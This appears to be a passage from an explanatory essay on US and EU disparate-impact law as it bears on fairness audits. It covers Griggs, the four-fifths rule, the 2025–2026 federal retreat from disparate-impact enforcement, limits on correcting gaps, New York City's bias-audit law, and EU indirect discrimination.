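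The auditor should state in advance what would count as completing the repair. The programme might agree to provide 1,000 places, offer them first to the patients it can trace, and pay money where a place is no longer useful. The rate ratio can't show when the repair is complete. If the rates stay at 30% for group B and 20% for group A, the ratio is 0.67 in both the tenth and fifteenth years of repayment, even though by the fifteenth the programme has provided 500 places too many. If group B is still sicker by then, it may have a good claim to the extra places, based on need rather than the past wrong.

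## What the law lets an auditor measure and an institution correct

An institution must stay within the law when it tries to close a gap or repay what it owes a group. American law on unequal outcome rates is most developed in employment. An employer may have to justify a practice that selects one group at a much lower rate than another, even if nobody meant to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate impact and distinguish it from disparate treatment, which is deliberately treating people differently because of their group.

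The disparate-impact doctrine comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Title VII has never required equal outcome rates. Since 2025 the federal government has been withdrawing its support for disparate-impact claims, but Congress hasn't changed the statute.

### From Griggs to the three steps

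Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma or a pass on general tests for its better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of the state's White men had finished high school, compared with 12% of its Black men, a ratio of 0.35. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against the company because the requirements kept out Black workers at a higher rate and were not significantly related to job performance. It did so even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

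The rates alone didn't decide the case, because Duke Power could have kept the requirement if the work had really needed a diploma. Removing it also helped White workers, since about two thirds of the state's White men had no diploma either.

Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that is hostile to the doctrine, describes how a case now proceeds:

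1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Suppose a warehouse hires only people who can lift 40 kg, and 600 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women pass the test. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.4, which is low enough to open a case. If the heaviest box weighs 25 kg, the warehouse will struggle to justify the test. A 25 kg test would pass 900 men and 700 women, a ratio of 0.78, which is still well short of parity. But if the job requires lifting 25 kg and no equally good alternative exists, that test is lawful.

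The first step requires more than an unbalanced workforce. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), most of an Alaskan salmon company's cannery workers were not White, while most of its other workers were. The Supreme Court held that this imbalance didn't establish a case, because the workers had to identify the practice that caused it. Congress reversed another part of the ruling in 1991 but left this requirement in place. An auditor therefore needs to know how many people from each group applied and how many passed each stage.

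### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact, their term for disparate impact, if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it comes from a small number of applicants.

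The rule therefore helps the agencies decide which gaps to look into. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 can still defend its test by validating it, for example by showing that people with higher scores later do the job better. Validation can be burdensome, and the Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 essential items of documentation for that kind of study, and 19 and 25 for the two other kinds that the Guidelines recognise.

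*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) held that a good ratio between final promotion rates isn't a complete defence either. A state agency used a written exam to decide which employees it would consider for promotion. The exam passed 54% of the Black candidates and 80% of the White candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The agency then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates (11 of 48, or 23%) than of the White candidates (35 of 259, or 14%).

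The Supreme Court nevertheless let Black employees who had failed the exam challenge it, because Title VII protects individuals, and promoting other Black employees didn't help those the exam had excluded. Andrews and colleagues make a similar objection to demographic parity.

### Do rate tests push employers towards quotas?

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, argues that disparate-impact liability gives employers a reason to hire by race. Suppose an employer has 500 jobs, and its test selects 300 of 1,000 White applicants and 200 of 1,000 Black applicants. The ratio of the Black selection rate to the White rate is 0.67. The employer could pay for a validation study and perhaps a lawsuit, or it could quietly replace 23 of the selected White applicants with Black applicants, which would raise the ratio to just above 0.8. The second option is cheaper,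 but it is disparate treatment.

The opinion argues that the government can't constitutionally pressure employers into discrimination that it couldn't carry out itself, and that nearly every employer feels this pressure because nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group. The Supreme Court shared part of this concern in 2015, when it accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but warned that liability for a statistical gap alone could lead to quotas.

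The opinion gives no figures for how often employers respond this way. Hertweck and colleagues cite research on software vendors who treat the four-fifths threshold as a hard constraint, which is some evidence that the rule affects whom companies select. But an employer can also close a gap by dropping a requirement that serves no purpose. The warehouse can switch to a 25 kg test for everybody without considering any applicant's sex. Title VII also states that it doesn't require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance.

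Defenders of the doctrine say it protects people who can do the job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues that it covers qualified workers of all backgrounds, including those whom AI screening tools reject for reasons even the employer can't explain. The argument is strongest for software, which can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. Amazon's recruitment tool, for example, marked down graduates of women's colleges.

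The opinion doesn't reject disparate impact altogether. It treats the doctrine as a way to "smoke out" likely intentional discrimination, and interprets each step in the employer's favour:

| | The opinion's interpretation | The warehouse's 40 kg test |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | The worker must prove that the practice itself caused the gap | Satisfied, since the gap is in the test results |
| Job-relatedness | The practice need only be a rational way to serve a valid purpose, and tests are presumed to qualify | Probably lawful if the warehouse says that stronger workers tire less |
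| Alternative | It must work as well and cost no more, and reasonable doubt favours the employer | The worker must prove that a 25 kg test is just as good |

Like Fleisher, the Office of Legal Counsel treats unequal rates as evidence, but only of intent. Unequal rates can also be a sign of carelessness. For example, the designers of the software that measured patients' needs by their spending may simply have picked a convenient figure. Under the opinion's interpretation, an employer could make a similar mistake in a hiring tool and face no liability, as long as the tool had some plausible link to the job and nobody could prove that a better one was available.

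*Griggs* is hard to reconcile with this interpretation, because the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The opinion responds that the risk of intentional discrimination was serious, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about the facts, but the Court's stated reason was that Congress had aimed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

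### What has changed since 2025

An April 2025 executive order, quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), set out to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The EEOC then decided to stop investigating such claims, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers were increasingly relying on AI tools that can have built-in biases.

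Other agencies followed. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money in December 2025. The Transportation Department announced a similar step in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). In July the Education Department said it would no longer treat school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

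*FTC pares back disparate impact* (Appel, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, gave up disparate-impact cases in August. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the agency's reasons were that such cases exceed its authority and effectively make companies take race into account.

How much a withdrawal matters depends on where the rule came from:

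| Area | Basis for disparate-impact claims | Can private claimants sue on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII, as Congress amended it in 1991 | Yes |
| Age discrimination at work | Federal statute, as the Supreme Court interpreted it in 2005 | Yes |
| Housing | Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court interpreted it in 2015 | Yes |
| Programmes that take federal money | Agency regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | No, since a Supreme Court ruling in 2001 |

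Title VI itself covers only intentional discrimination, so a department that rescinds its Title VI regulation removes the federal rule against unintentional disparities in the programmes it funds, unless another statute applies. Private lawsuits can't replace that rule, because private claimants couldn't enforce the regulation even before it was rescinded.

Employment is different because the statute itself covers disparate impact. Crowell & Moring note that the Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable. A worker normally has to file a charge with the EEOC before suing, but can go to court even if the agency declines to act. State agencies can still enforce their own laws.

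The courts could still narrow Title VII. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Louisiana v. Callais* that a section of the Voting Rights Act imposes liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel applies this reasoning to Title VII. If the Court does the same, workers will win far fewer cases even though the text of the statute won't have changed.

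### Are the Guidelines still in force?

The EEOC's rescission of the 1978 Guidelines does not appear to be final as of early December 2026. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the agency planned to take final action in November, effective January 2027, but agencies often miss such dates. By October the EEOC had sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC is handling the Guidelines' record-keeping rules separately and must take public comments before it can end them.

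Even a final EEOC rule wouldn't remove the Guidelines everywhere, because other agencies adopted them too. The EEOC says in its summary that its action would not affect how those agencies apply them. The Labor Department's copy, *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations.

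National Law Review notes that rescinding the Guidelines could make compliance harder for some employers. They would still have to show that a challenged test is job-related, but would lose the officially approved method of showing it. Courts might continue to apply the Guidelines' principles, so an employer that discards its validation studies could regret it. A gap in selection rates could still matter legally without the four-fifths rule, because the statute requires a disparate impact but doesn't set a number for it.

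In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) also proposed to abolish six workforce reports. In one of them, private employers with at least 100 employees count their workers each year by job category, sex, race and ethnicity. The agency estimates that reporting takes 5.2 million hours and costs about $273 million a year. According to Seyfarth, the commissioners approved the proposal by two votes to one, but the vote didn't itself end the reports. Kotagal defended the data as useful for disparate-impact analysis, validation studies and employers' own checks.

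An auditor can't calculate an outcome rate from these reports because they count employees but not rejected applicants. They can still show outsiders where to look, for example if a company has many women in its offices but almost none among its managers. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* adds that workforce data can help either side in a discrimination case, so employers would also lose potential evidence if they stopped collecting it.

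### How far an employer may go to close a gap

An employer that finds a gap in selection rates isn't free to correct it however it likes. The simplest way to equalise rates is to give each group its own cut-off, but the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Many of the methods that computer scientists have devised for achieving parity adjust scores or cut-offs in this way.

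An employer can also break the law by throwing out test results. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters an exam for promotion to lieutenant, which 25 of 43 White candidates (58%), 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%) passed. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding them was discrimination. Before an employer does this, it needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose a disparate-impact case, and a pass-rate ratio far below four fifths isn't enough. New Haven also needed strong evidence that the exam wasn't job-related, or that the city had turned down an equally good alternative with less impact.

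The Court left employers free to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. An auditor should therefore examine a hiring tool on trial data, while the employer can still change it for everyone. Once real applicants have their results, any change will take something away from identifiable people.

The law is somewhat more permissive of voluntary affirmative action. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a training scheme for skilled jobs at an aluminium plant in Louisiana. Fewer than 2% of the plant's skilled workers were Black, compared with 39% of the local labour force. The company and the union reserved half of the training places for Black workers until the two shares roughly matched. The Court allowed this because the scheme was temporary, displaced no White workers and left half of the places open to them.

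*Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) extended this reasoning to sex. A California county agency with no women in its 238 skilled craft jobs promoted a woman to road dispatcher over a man who had scored 75 to her 73 in an interview. The Court upheld the promotion. Neither case required the employer to prove its own past discrimination, so these rulings let employers respond to an imbalance without the evidence of wrongdoing that corrective justice requires.

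*Weber* and *Johnson* now look fragile as precedents. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. That ruling concerned the Constitution and Title VI, so it didn't overrule either precedent, but the Office of Legal Counsel suggests that it and later rulings have weakened both. In June, the EEOC (2026) voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, reasoning that Title VII gives every individual the same protection.

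J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* notes that an agency can't reverse the Supreme Court's decisions by withdrawing its guidance. The withdrawal does increase the risk to employers, however. Employers who followed the old guidelines could defend themselves by showing good-faith reliance on them, but according to DirectEmployers (2026), that defence no longer covers actions taken after the rescission.

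### Past discrimination as a legal basis for correction

The 2023 ruling left an exception that lets institutions use race to remedy specific, identified instances of past discrimination that broke the law. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang had seen the importance of such remedies in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), which looked for a legal basis for algorithms that take race into account. They argued that courts might treat many technical fairness methods as illegal racial preferences, and that the case law on government contracts offered a better defence than the diversity argument universities were then using.

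Under the contracting cases, a public body can take race into account if it has strong evidence of its own part in discrimination and fits the remedy to the harm. Ho and Xiang proposed applying the same standard to algorithms. An institution would estimate how much of a gap its own conduct had caused and correct only that portion. Adjusting the scores until the rates matched would usually go too far, because some of the gap might have other causes.

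*City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson* (1989) shows how strict the requirements for evidence can be. Richmond, Virginia, required the main contractors on city building projects to subcontract at least 30% of each contract's value to minority-owned firms. About half of the city's residents were Black, but minority-owned firms had received only 0.67% of its main contracts. The Supreme Court rejected the scheme, partly because the city had compared that figure with the minority share of residents instead of the share of qualified firms that were minority-owned. If that share had been 2%, the relevant gap would have been 1.3 percentage points rather than about 49.

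This approach fits corrective justice better than demographic parity does, because it depends on who caused the gap. It also needs records that few institutions have, and an institution that compiles them produces evidence against itself. An employer with good records would still have to obey the 1991 ban on adjusting test scores by group.

The hypothetical care programme, which rejected patients from group B because of prejudice for ten years, would have the strongest legal position if it traced those patients and offered places to the ones it had wronged. They would qualify because of what the programme did to them. If the groups were racial, reserving 100 places a year for any applicant from group B would be a racial preference. To defend it, the programme would have to show that its own illegal discrimination had caused the shortfall and that no narrower remedy would repair it.

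### Compulsory audits in New York City and the states

New York City went further than federal law by making employers publish their rates. Under Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer that relies heavily on an automated tool to screen candidates needs an independent bias audit every year. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

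The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies as long as it publishes the figure and meets the other requirements. The city treats rates as information that applicants and regulators may want, and leaves the question of discrimination to other laws.

Few employers seem to have complied. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The other 373 hadn't necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing report is a violation.

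In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Some states have instead applied their discrimination laws to software. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups, or from using postcodes as a stand-in for those groups. California's rules of October 2025 require employers to keep records of automated decisions for four years, and make an employer's efforts to test for bias relevant to its defence. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that cover housing and lending as well as employment. National Law Review warns that a national employer that relaxed its checks because of the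 federal changes could still be liable under state law.

### European law

European Union law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. A neutral rule is unlawful if it puts people of a particular ethnic origin or sex at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. EU law has no four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court thought this gap too small, on its face, to establish indirect discrimination, but said a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time.

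EU law also allows some preferences. In 1995 the European Court of Justice rejected a rule in the German city of Bremen that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. Two years later, it accepted a similar rule from another German state that let the employer make an exception for an individual man.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies hiring software as high-risk. Its developers must examine their training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, but the Act doesn't require equal outcome rates. These duties were originally to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

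Many European auditors lack the data they need to compare outcome rates across ethnic groups. EU privacy law restricts the use of information about ethnic origin, and many employers never collect it. The AI Act makes a narrow exception that lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, isn't adequate. They must delete it once they have finished.
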